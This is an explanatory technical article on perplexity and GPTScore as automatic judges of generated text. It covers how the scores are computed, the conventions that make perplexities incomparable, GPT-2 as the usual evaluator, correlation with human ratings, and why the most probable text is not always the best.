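# GPTScore and perplexity as automatic judges of generated text, and their limits on specialist content

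## How a language model turns a text into a score

Perplexity and GPTScore both measure the quality of a text automatically, using a language model's estimate of how probable the text's words are. Perplexity uses the text alone. GPTScore, which Fu, Ng and colleagues proposed in *GPTScore* (2023), uses the probability of the text given an instruction and usually a source, such as the article being summarized.

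Translation systems, summarizers and chatbots produce far more text than people can read and rate. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, call cheap evaluation a key challenge (a PLM is a pre-trained language model). Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text, a human-written answer to the same task. Someone has to write the reference first, and a good answer scores badly if its wording differs. GPTScore and perplexity instead use a language model, which can score a text without a reference.

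Using a language model's probabilities to score text assumes that a model trained on a lot of competent writing will assign higher probability to competent writing than to bad writing. The model that supplies the probabilities, called the evaluator model, need not be the one that wrote the text. The assumption may hold for a given evaluator on news summaries but not on radiology reports.

### From tokens to perplexity

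A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. To generate text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, the program runs the same computation but looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. Scoring involves no random choice, so the same evaluator gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding.

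The chain rule of probability turns these separate predictions into a probability for the whole text. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes too small to handle, so practitioners take logarithms and add. The sum is the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

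Every additional token pushes this sum further below zero, unless the evaluator was certain of it, so a long text has a lower total than a short one of the same predictability. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average. Perplexity reverses the sign of that average and undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

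Take a text of four tokens to which an evaluator gives the probabilities below.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Whole text | 0.0025 (product) | −5.99 (sum) |

The average log-probability is −5.99 / 4, or about −1.50, and the perplexity is about 4.47. This is usually read as equivalent to choosing among 4.47 equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the evaluator, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the evaluator assigned every token a probability of 1.

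Real sentences score much higher. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 large as the evaluator and obtained 77.3 for a plain Wikipedia sentence about Nero's rulings in favour of the lower class, and 10.4 for a list of wrestling and football video games. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a GPT-2 perplexity of 25.4 for ordinary web pages, measured on 256 passages of 512 tokens each. Highly repetitive text falls far below that figure and near-random text far above it. The scale therefore has no threshold beyond which a text counts as good, and in these examples the list of game titles gets a better (lower) score than the well-formed sentence.

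### Why two perplexities may not be comparable

Whoever applies the formula must decide how to treat the first token, which has nothing before it, and how to average over many texts. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) leaves the first token out, so a text of 1,024 tokens yields 1,023 scored predictions. It computes a perplexity for each text and takes the mean, whereas *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on generating long texts, pools its blocks of text, weighting each by its number of tokens. For two equally long texts with perplexities of 10 and 40, the mean of the perplexities is 25, while averaging the log-probabilities before converting to perplexity gives 20.

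An evaluator can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. A simple way to score a longer document is to cut it into separate blocks, but the tokens at the start of each block then have almost no context and look less predictable than they are. Overlapping the blocks reduces this problem. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports results from both methods for GPT-2 large on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was 19.44 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 when the window moved forward 512 tokens at a time.

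Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a second evaluator gives the four-token text above the same total probability, 0.0025, but its tokenizer splits the text into two tokens. The average now runs over two tokens, so the perplexity is 20 instead of 4.47. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

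*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) makes the same point with untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so its perplexity is about equal to its vocabulary size. A model with a 10,000-token vocabulary would therefore look about five times better on perplexity than one with a 50,000-token vocabulary, though neither has learned anything.

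The common fix is bits per byte, which divides the total negative log-likelihood, in base-2 logarithms, by the number of bytes in the raw text. The byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so *Objective vs. Search* treats the result as directly comparable between models. Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree. Bits per byte equals tokens per byte times bits per token, and a larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second by amounts that don't cancel. Among their untrained models, the vocabulary size with the best score was about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Bits per byte is still an improvement because it corrects the arithmetic in the two-token example, but some of the difference between two models' scores can come from their tokenizers. Scoring all the texts with one evaluator, under one set of conventions, avoids this problem.

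### GPT-2 as the usual evaluator

Much of the research literature uses GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, as the evaluator. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four sizes, from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI's later release notes give the sizes as 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million, and both sets of figures are in use. Researchers usually call the four sizes small, medium, large and XL.

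To train GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had received at least three points of "karma" from other users. After cleaning, this left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, with no link created after December 2017. They removed Wikipedia so that the data would not overlap with common tests. The resulting dataset, WebText, is a broad sample of what English-speaking internet users found worth sharing, with no selection for medicine, law or engineering. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, built up from single bytes, so the model can assign a probability to any string, including a drug name or chemical formula absent from its training data. It can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

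GPT-2 is tiny and old by the standards of late 2026, but practical advantages keep it in use as an evaluator. OpenAI published the code and the weights of even the largest version, and Hugging Face distributes the small model under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone can download it and run it on modest hardware, and because the weights do not change, groups can reproduce each other's figures. The software also returns the average negative log-probability directly, so computing a perplexity takes a few lines of code. Large commercial models can be costly. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on samples of their datasets because OpenAI charged so much for access.

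In 2022, Wang and colleagues called GPT-2 the mainstream choice for computing perplexity. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, still name GPT-2 large as the typical evaluator for generated text. Hugging Face's page for the small model, *GPT-2*, showed about 10.1 million downloads in one month in mid-2026, though that figure covers all uses, not only scoring. The same page repeats OpenAI's caution that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and that OpenAI does not support uses that require the generated text to be true. The caution is about generating text, but a score computed from the same probabilities has the same weakness.

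### Scoring a model and scoring a text

Researchers use the perplexity formula for two different jobs, and the word "perplexity" alone does not reveal which one they mean.

Validation perplexity is used to evaluate models by measuring how well each one predicts the same human-written text, which is kept out of the training data. Radford and colleagues used it this way on WikiText-2, where perplexity fell as model size increased, from 29.41 for the small model to 22.76, 19.93 and finally 18.34 for XL. These figures can be interpreted only relative to the test set. XL scored 8.63 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 42.16 on a set of shuffled single sentences.

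Perplexity is still used this way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a shared measure for AI developers. As a first step, OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published the results of 13 of its models on a fixed body of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity on that code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A comparison between developers would also have to account for their different tokenizers. The exercise uses perplexity to measure models and does not grade any piece of writing.

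Generative perplexity instead keeps the evaluator fixed and compares texts generated by different systems. Researchers adopted it partly because diffusion language models, which start from a noisy or masked sequence and refine many positions in parallel, cannot in practice compute the exact probability of a given text, since too many paths lead to it. Researchers therefore cannot calculate validation perplexity, so they have GPT-2 score the system's output. Franca and Tong object that the two numbers measure different things. Lower perplexity on a fixed human text means that the model comes closer to the way people write, whereas lower perplexity on generated text means that the output is more predictable to GPT-2, which can happen simply because the outputs have become less varied.

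The two uses can rank the same models in opposite order. GPT-2 XL predicts human text better than GPT-2 large does on WikiText-2. But *SOL* (2026), a paper on measuring the gap between generated and human text, reports that GPT-2 large's output scores better than GPT-2 XL's when GPT-2 large is the evaluator. A reader who used generative perplexity to measure model quality would therefore pick the weaker model.

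Probabilities can also be used to choose between two versions of a passage. *Objective vs. Search* reports grammar tests in which a model is given a correct sentence and a minimally altered incorrect one, and passes if it assigns the correct one a higher log-probability per token. The two sentences share a topic, a style and most of their words, so much of what would otherwise affect the score is the same for both.

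### Testing a score against human ratings

The standard way to test whether any of these scores tracks quality is to correlate it with existing human ratings of the same texts. The ratings usually cover one aspect at a time, such as fluency or factual consistency. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation between the two sets of values is to a straight line. Most tests of text scores use rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the items and run from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

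Spearman's ρ compares the rank that each text receives from the two methods. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of text $i$ and there are $n$ texts without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's τ is the share of text pairs that the score puts in the same order as people do, minus the share that it puts in the opposite order. Suppose people rank five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the score ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is 0.6. Spearman's ρ for the same data is 0.8, so τ values should not be compared with ρ values.

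If there are no ties, the share of pairs that a score orders the same way people do is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ. A τ of 0.3 therefore means 65% of pairs match, compared with an expected 50% for random ordering. Since low perplexity is supposed to be good, a useful perplexity score correlates negatively with human ratings unless the researchers flip the sign first.

The same scores and ratings can produce quite different correlations depending on how researchers group them. Fu and colleagues define two groupings:

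- At the sample level, they correlate score and rating among the different systems' outputs for one source text, then average over all sources. They use this for summaries and translations.
- At the dataset level, they put the outputs for all sources into one pool and compute a single correlation. They use this for chatbot replies.

Other studies work at the system level: they average each system's scores and ratings over all its texts, and correlate the averages.

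A constructed example shows how far sample-level and pooled correlations can differ. Three systems each summarize two articles. People rate the summaries of the first article 6, 5 and 4, and those of the second 3, 2 and 1. The evaluator's average log-probabilities are −1.2, −1.1 and −1.0 for the first article and −2.2, −2.1 and −2.0 for the second. Within each article, the evaluator reverses the human ranking, so the sample-level correlation is −1. Across all six summaries, Spearman's ρ is about +0.54, because the first article's summaries all have higher ratings and higher log-probabilities than the second's. A user who relied on this score to choose the best summary of a given article would do worse than by picking at random.

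System-level results average a score over hundreds of texts, which cancels much of the error on individual ones. A score may therefore rank ten systems almost correctly and still be a poor guide to which of two texts is better. Ten systems also provide only ten data points, so one unusually bad system can raise the correlation considerably.

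## How GPTScore works

GPTScore is the perplexity calculation with a prompt in front of the text. The prompt describes the task and the quality to judge, and it usually includes the source, but only the text's tokens count towards the score. Fu and colleagues published the final version in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### Building the prompt

The user starts with a task description, such as a request to summarize an article, and an aspect definition, which names the one quality to judge. In the paper, the definitions are questions, such as "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?" for fluency or, for chatbots, whether the system displays "a likeable personality".

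Fu and colleagues cover 22 aspects across four tasks: summarization, translation, replying in a conversation, and data-to-text (turning table entries into sentences). They report 37 datasets in their abstract but list nine in their appendix. The figure of 37 matches the number of dataset-and-aspect pairs.

A template then puts the pieces in order. The appendix gives this one for the fluency of a summary:

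```
Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text: {src}

Tl;dr{hypo}
```

The program replaces `{src}` with the source article and `{hypo}` with the summary under test (translation researchers call a system's output a "hypothesis"). "Tl;dr" stands for "too long; didn't read", which people online write before a short summary. Fu and colleagues turned the question about grammar into a request for a fluent summary and put the summary under test where the response would go.

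The templates for other aspects of a summary differ from this one by only a few words. The request for coherence is for "a coherent summary", and the one for informativeness is for a summary that "captures the key points". Some requests overlap. The relevance template also includes a request for "consistent details", and the data-to-text template for fluency combines the requests for informativeness and naturalness.

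Small differences in layout can also affect the result. The template in the main text has a space between "Tl;dr" and the summary, but the version in the appendix does not. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches a space to the word after it, so the summary's first token and that token's probability differ between the two layouts. CAPPr, a Python library for scoring supplied completions, lets the user set whether a prompt ends with a space.

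### From prompt to score

The evaluator model processes the filled-in template in one pass. The program then looks up the probability of each summary token, given the prompt and the summary's earlier tokens, and ignores the probabilities of the prompt's tokens. This procedure is called teacher forcing because the model predicts each token from the supplied text instead of from its own earlier predictions.

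Let the text be $h = h_1, \dots, h_m$, the task description $d$, the aspect definition $a$, and the source or reference text $S$. The template $T$ combines the last three. Then

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, T(d, a, S)).$$

The weight $w_t$ can make some tokens count more than others, but Fu and colleagues weight all tokens equally, so a comma counts as much as a name or a dose.

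The four-token text from the previous section can also be scored with a prompt that contains an article on the same subject. The evaluator then assigns higher probabilities to the second, third and fourth tokens, because those words appear in the article. The figures in the last column are invented.

| | Text alone | Text after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Token 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
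| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Token 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum of logarithms | −5.99 | −3.00 |
| Average | −1.50 | −0.75 |

When all tokens have equal weight and their log probabilities are averaged, GPTScore is minus the logarithm of the text's perplexity given the prompt. In the example, that perplexity falls from 4.47 to 2.11. The first token no longer needs a special convention, because the prompt comes before it. Unlike with perplexity, a higher GPTScore is better, meaning one closer to zero. The scores of 0.9 and 0.8 in the paper's overview diagram must be illustrative, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

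The program that computes GPTScore must average over only the tokens of the text being judged. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses the same kind of average to estimate whether a model's own answer is correct. Four-fifths of the tokens that its model generates are formatting or a longer version of the answer, so the main score covers only the tokens of the short answer. An average over all the tokens would mostly measure how predictable the formatting is. The problem is worse for GPTScore if the program fails to exclude the prompt, because the prompt can contain a news article ten times as long as the summary being judged.

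Scoring text with a chat model takes one more step. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each message, so text without those markers is unlike what the model normally produces. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but do not state, builds the sequence that would exist if the model had generated the answer itself, including the markers, and then reads off the probabilities.

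### Scoring from the source or from a reference

The text $S$ in the prompt can be the source or a human-written reference. Fu and colleagues choose between them based on how people made the ratings they compare GPTScore with. The people who rated the news summaries could see the article, so the evaluator gets it too.

Fu and colleagues use the reference to score translation because the source is in Chinese and their study concentrates on English. The template asks the evaluator to rewrite the English reference, with the cue "In other words" before the text under test, so it treats translation as paraphrase. They also use the reference for data-to-text, since its source is a table of entries and not ordinary prose. In the 2023 preprint, however, they write that they score both tasks from the source, although the reasons they give are reasons for avoiding it.

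Requiring a reference removes one of the method's attractions and changes what the evaluator can detect. If the reference omits a detail from the source, the prompt contains nothing to support a translation that correctly includes it.

With the reference templates, GPTScore can score either the generated text given the reference or the reference given the generated text. The first score tends to fall when the generated text contains material that the reference does not support. The second tends to fall when the generated text omits something in the reference, because nothing in the prompt then makes those words more likely.

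### Plain, instruction and examples

The paper compares three settings, which Fu and colleagues control in their code with two switches, one for the instruction and one for the examples:

- Plain: the evaluator gets the source or reference and a minimal cue.
- Instruction: the prompt also states the task and the aspect.
- Instruction plus examples: the prompt also contains a few completed cases before the one to be scored.

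According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, GPTScore removes the need for labelled data. That is true of the first two settings, but someone has to select good examples for the third. Each example is a source followed by a good output. The template has no place for a rating, so the evaluator gets no bad outputs for contrast.

Fu and colleagues tried up to 12 examples on translation. Examples generally improved agreement with human ratings, though for accuracy the gain levelled off after about four, and a single example could make small evaluators worse. They report that the choice of examples mattered a great deal on data-to-text. Their summarization results cover only the plain and instruction settings. Examples would be hard to fit into a summarization prompt for GPT-2, because its 1,024-token limit must cover the instruction, every example article and summary,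 the article being summarized and the summary to be scored.

### What the instruction can change

In the summarization, translation and data-to-text templates, the instruction can affect the score only by changing the probabilities of the tokens already in the text, and the evaluator never generates an answer to the question "is this fluent?".

An instruction changes the ranking of texts only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. Suppose summary A's log-probability averages −1.40 per token with the plain prompt and summary B's averages −1.60. An instruction that raises both averages by 0.05 leaves A ahead. B overtakes A only if its increase exceeds A's by more than 0.20. Since the fluency and relevance prompts contain the same article and differ by only a few words, an evaluator that responds weakly to those words will rank summaries almost identically for both aspects.

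The fluency and factuality scores also respond to the same faults. An unexpected name lowers the score under the fluency prompt, and clumsy grammar lowers it under the factuality prompt, because in both cases the evaluator assigns low probability to a token. Both scores therefore measure how probable the text is, under different prompts. How much they differ depends on the evaluator, and a user can check this by correlating the two sets of scores.

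### GPT-2 and instructions

The instruction should matter most for models that developers have trained to follow instructions. Of the 19 evaluators in the paper, that description fits the five Flan-T5 models and the five GPT-3 models. The other nine, in the GPT-2 and OPT families, learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. (OPT is a set of openly released models from Meta.)

GPT-2 processes a request to generate a fluent summary as more text to continue. The request can influence later tokens only to the extent that similar wording came before particular kinds of writing in the training data. "Tl;dr" is a stronger cue because Reddit users and others regularly put it before real summaries, and Radford and colleagues had already used it in 2019 to get summaries from GPT-2. The prompt's effect on GPT-2 therefore probably comes mostly from the source text and this cue.

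On one set of news summaries, adding the instruction raised the rank correlation between GPT-2 medium's scores and human fluency ratings from 0.28 to 0.31, while the correlation for relevance stayed at 0.28. The gain for fluency may not mean that GPT-2 followed the instruction, because words such as "fluent" and "grammatical" may make formal prose more probable. A direct test would give the evaluator the instruction for the wrong aspect and check whether agreement with the ratings fell. The paper's additional experiments vary the number of examples and combine related aspects, but do not include this test.

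Training a model on instructions and human feedback did not reliably make it a better evaluator. Fu and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model tuned on human feedback, did worse than the earlier text-davinci-001 in most settings, and they could not explain why.

The paper's "GPT-2" results don't cover GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The researchers set a minimum of 350 million for a fair comparison with the other families, so the smallest GPT-2 they tested has 355 million. A group that uses GPT-2 small for GPTScore therefore has no result in the paper to rely on. The "GPT-2" averages include GPT-J-6B, a separate model from the research group EleutherAI with about four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2.

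### Sum or average

For example, one summary of an article might have 10 tokens, each with a log-probability of −2.0, and another summary of the same article might have 20 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1.5.

| | Summary 1 (10 tokens) | Summary 2 (20 tokens) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −20 | −30 | Summary 1 |
| Average | −2.0 | −1.5 | Summary 2 |

When token log-probabilities are summed, the first summary comes out about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) more probable than the second, mostly because it is shorter, even though each of its tokens is less predictable.

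The formula for GPTScore is a weighted sum with equal weights, but the paper doesn't give their value. Weights of 1 give a plain sum, and weights of $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of tokens, give the average. A formula written as a sum can stand for an average in practice. BARTScore, an earlier method from Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), has a formula of the same form, and its code, *bart_score.py*, adds up the token losses and divides by the length of the scored text.

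Common software makes it easier to average the tokens' log-probabilities than to sum them. With the library described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a user can exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss by giving them a special label, then reverse the sign of the loss to get an averaged GPTScore. Multiplying this average by the number of scored tokens gives the sum.

EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note on scoring the answer options in tests, explains that summing token log-probabilities favours shorter options. Averaging them reduces this bias, but the result depends on the tokenizer, as perplexity does. That dependence matters less when one evaluator scores every text. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models learn from their training data, also uses the average to reduce bias towards answers of a particular length. It then converts the average back into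 a probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This would be 0.14 for the first summary above and 0.22 for the second.

The sum and the average rank candidates identically if every candidate has the same number of tokens. They also give the same ranking when the program scores a fixed reference given each system's output, since the scored tokens are then the same for every system. When the program scores the generated texts themselves and they vary in length, a reported GPTScore is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a sum or an average.

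### Other ways to get a score from a language model

Several methods are similar enough to GPTScore to be confused with it. They differ mainly in which tokens the score is computed from and how the user specifies the aspect to evaluate.

| Method | Where the score comes from | How the user specifies the aspect |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Tokens of the generated text or reference | Choice of which text to score given which |
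| T5Score | Tokens of the generated text or reference | Mainly through training on human ratings |
| GPTScore | Usually tokens of the generated text | Wording of the prompt |
| Probability of "yes" | The answer to a question about the text | Wording of the question |
| Stated rating | A number or verdict that the model writes | Wording of the question |

BARTScore uses BART, a model with one part that encodes the input and another that generates the output. It needs no written instruction. For example, it measures faithfulness by the probability of a summary given its source, and coverage by the probability of the reference given the summary. There are only a few such combinations, and none of them corresponds to "interesting" or "polite". Yuan and colleagues get better results after further training on news summaries and paraphrases, and their code defaults to a model already trained on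 news summaries. The code also cuts off any input beyond 1,024 tokens without a warning, so facts after that point in a long source don't affect the score.

T5Score (Qin, Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2022) adds training on human ratings. It starts from mT5, a multilingual model, and trains it to assign higher probabilities to outputs that people rated higher. The model thus learns directly what raters prefer, which it doesn't learn from ordinary text prediction. This training requires rated examples, and preferences learned from rated news translations may not carry over to other kinds of text. GPTScore was partly a response to such problems. Fu and colleagues, who include Liu, argue that training a separate evaluator for each task and domain is impractical.

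#### The probability of "yes"

A user can also put the text inside the prompt, ask a question about it, and measure the probability the evaluator assigns to the answer "yes". UniEval (Zhong et al., 2022) does this with a T5 model trained to answer yes-or-no questions, and compares the probability of "yes" with that of "no".

The GPTScore paper switches to this approach for chatbots. Its templates present a conversation, ask a question such as "Are the responses of AI interesting?", offer yes and no as options, and end with the answer "Yes". The conversation is part of the prompt, and the fixed answer is scored in its place, so the score depends on how the evaluator would answer the question. GPTScore results for chatbots and for summaries therefore come from different kinds of measurement.

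The wording of the question can greatly affect how well GPTScore matches human ratings. When scoring whether replies were interesting, Fu and colleagues raised one GPT-3 model's correlation with human ratings from 0.31 to 0.49 by asking about an interesting response that was also "specific and engaging". The question in another template is whether the responses are "generic or specific to the conversation", but the only answers are yes and no, so a high probability of "yes" has no clear meaning.

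Scoring a reply by the probability of "yes" alone, without considering "no", adds another source of error. Suppose an evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10 for one reply, and gives each 0.40 for another. The second reply has the higher probability of "yes", but dividing by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" gives 75% for the first reply and 50% for the second. The chatbot templates include only the "yes" answer, so they don't allow this correction.

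#### A judge's stated rating

An LLM judge writes its verdict, such as a rating from 1 to 5, in response to the user's question. People can interpret the scale, and the judge can add reasons, although these may not be what produced the rating. The question can be as specific as the user likes, for instance whether a summary gives the same dose as its source. Answering well requires a model that can follow the question and compare the two texts, so GPT-2 is not capable enough for this method. GPTScore needs only a model that predicts text, but a score of −1.4 can only be used to compare a summary with others scored the same way, not to judge whether it is good.

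Stated ratings are also coarse. A judge that gives most texts a 4 cannot rank them, and if the software samples answers at random, a second run may give a different number. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a way to get finer scores by prompting ChatGPT for only a research quality score from 1* to 4* and retrieving the five most probable tokens at each position of the reply. The program finds the position that holds the score, keeps the alternatives that are valid scores, and rescales their probabilities. It assigns zero probability to any score outside the top five tokens.

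Suppose the judge gives 3* a probability of 0.60, 4* a probability of 0.30 and 2* a probability of 0.05. Its stated rating is 3*, but the average weighted by the rescaled probabilities is 3.26. The average distinguishes this article from another that also gets a 3* but has 2* as its second most probable score. Like GPTScore, this calculation uses token probabilities, but those of the judge's rating rather than the article's words.

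The same model can produce two unrelated numbers for one text, and asking it for a rating can change the rest of its output. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* adds a field for the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The extra field changes what the model writes, so the model has to generate its answers again in a separate run. Accuracy was about the same, at 0.80 against 0.81. GPTScore avoids this problem because the text is fixed before scoring begins.

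### Which models can supply the probabilities

GPTScore needs the probability of every token in a text supplied to the model. Many commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the tokens the model has just generated, plus a few alternatives at each position. That is enough for a judge's rating, as in the ChatGPT study, but not for GPTScore. The next word of a real summary is often not among the top five candidates, and the interface then returns no probability for it.

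OpenAI's older completions interface can support GPTScore because a program can send the prompt and the text together, request no new tokens, and receive a log-probability for each token it sent. Support varies by model. The CAPPr library's documentation lists OpenAI's completions models as compatible, except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A provider can withdraw this access at any time, and a chat interface that offers log-probabilities may return them only for its own replies. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute the probability of any text that fits in the model's context, so GPTScore is mostly a method for open-weight models.

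## Why predictable text is not always good text

Perplexity and GPTScore both depend on the premise that better text is more probable. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, states that lower generative perplexity "empirically correlates with higher perceived fluency". But Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, points out that a story reader may prefer "she takes the yacht to school" to the same sentence with "bus", even though the bus sentence has better perplexity because "bus" is the more probable word. One example doesn't show how often the premise fails, so researchers have had to collect ratings to find out.

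### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues chose 100 machine-written continuations of short prompts, covering a wide range of log-likelihoods, and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The average rating rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this the likelihood trap.

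Their examples below show continuations from each end of the range, all following a prompt about a company that has changed its phone menu. The values in the last column are for an assumed length of 30 tokens, as in the paper's main experiment.

| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Perplexity at 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled names and symbols | −229 | about 2,100 |
| A plausible remark about phone numbers | −86 | about 18 |
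| A few new words, then the prompt again | −23 | about 2 |

At the same length, the turning point of −58 is a perplexity of about 7.

The likelihood trap, where more probable text gets worse ratings, rarely affects text sampled at random. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at random from GPT-2 large, fewer than 0.5% of the continuations were more probable than the turning point where the trap begins. Among the rest, more probable text tended to get better ratings. The trap matters when someone picks the best-scoring text out of many or tunes a system to improve its score, since both push towards text beyond the turning point.

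Beam search is a standard way to look for the most probable text. At each step, it keeps only the few most probable partial texts. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports human ratings in which continuations from beam search averaged 2.00 out of 5, the lowest of any method, against 3.26 for human text. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) note in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* that the most probable output under a translation model is often the empty string.

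### Why people do not write the most probable text

Later papers build on the explanation from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019). In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, they had GPT-2 large continue the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and used the same model to compute perplexity. The human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38. Beam search produced bland or repetitive text with a perplexity of 1.48. Sampling from the model's full distribution gave a perplexity of 22.73, and much of that text was incoherent.

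Beam search can miss more probable texts, but Holtzman and colleagues argue that finding them would move the output further from human writing, because human text is already far less probable per token than what beam search finds. They conjecture that the lower probability of human text is a property of language itself. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers avoid stating the obvious, and a text in which every word is as predictable as possible would do little but state the obvious. They therefore recommend generating text whose perplexity is close to that of human text, not as low as possible.

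Meister and colleagues hypothesized that people prefer texts that carry about as much information as the model's average output, where a text's information is measured by its negative log-probability. On stories and news summaries, raters gave higher scores to texts within one standard deviation of that average, and the worst-rated stories were mostly too predictable.

If quality peaks at a middle level of predictability, the correlation between a likelihood score and human ratings depends on which texts are tested. It can be strongly positive for a set of clumsy texts and negative for a set of bland ones, even with the same evaluator and raters.

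### The entropy term in generative perplexity

A generator has a further way to lower its score, which appears only when researchers average over many outputs. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text, $R$ a language model and $L$ the number of tokens in each text. The validation perplexity of $R$ is based on the average of $-\log R(x)$ over human texts. Since

$$-\log R(x) = -\log P(x) + \log \frac{P(x)}{R(x)},$$

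averaging each part separately gives

$$\log \text{ValPPL}(R) = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(P) + \text{KL}(P\,\|\,R)\right].$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of human text, its average unpredictability even to a perfect model. $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the unpredictability added by using $R$ instead of the true distribution, and is zero only when the two match. $H(P)$ depends only on the test data, so if two models share a tokenizer, the one with the lower validation perplexity always has the smaller divergence from human text.

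Generative perplexity averages over the outputs of a generator $G$, with $R$ now the fixed evaluator:

$$\log \text{GenPPL}(G) = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + \text{KL}(G\,\|\,R)\right].$$

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) sets out this decomposition, and Franca and Tong compare it with the one for validation perplexity. In this decomposition, the entropy term is the entropy of the tested system's output, so less varied output can be enough to lower the score.

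Suppose only four texts exist, each one token long, and people write them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The evaluator has learned these probabilities perfectly. The last column below tests each generator as a model of the human texts.

| Generator | $H(G)$ | $\text{KL}(G\,\Vert\,R)$ | Generative perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes as people do | 1.28 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
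| Writes all four equally often | 1.39 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Always writes the first text | 0 | 0.92 | 2.5 | infinite |

Suppose human writing consisted of only four texts, some more predictable than others. If a language model judges generators by the perplexity of their output, a generator that always repeats the most predictable text beats one that has learned human writing perfectly, because the perfect one also produces the less predictable texts. Validation perplexity, which measures how well a generator predicts human texts, ranks the repeating generator last because it gives three of the four texts a probability of zero.

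For any evaluator $R$, let $x^*$ be the most probable text under $R$. A generator $G$ that always emits $x^*$ achieves the lowest possible average of $-\log R(x)$, which is $-\log R(x^*)$. The divergence term, $\text{KL}(G\,\|\,R)$, doesn't prevent this because it penalizes $G$ for writing text that is improbable under $R$, but not for leaving out most of what people write.

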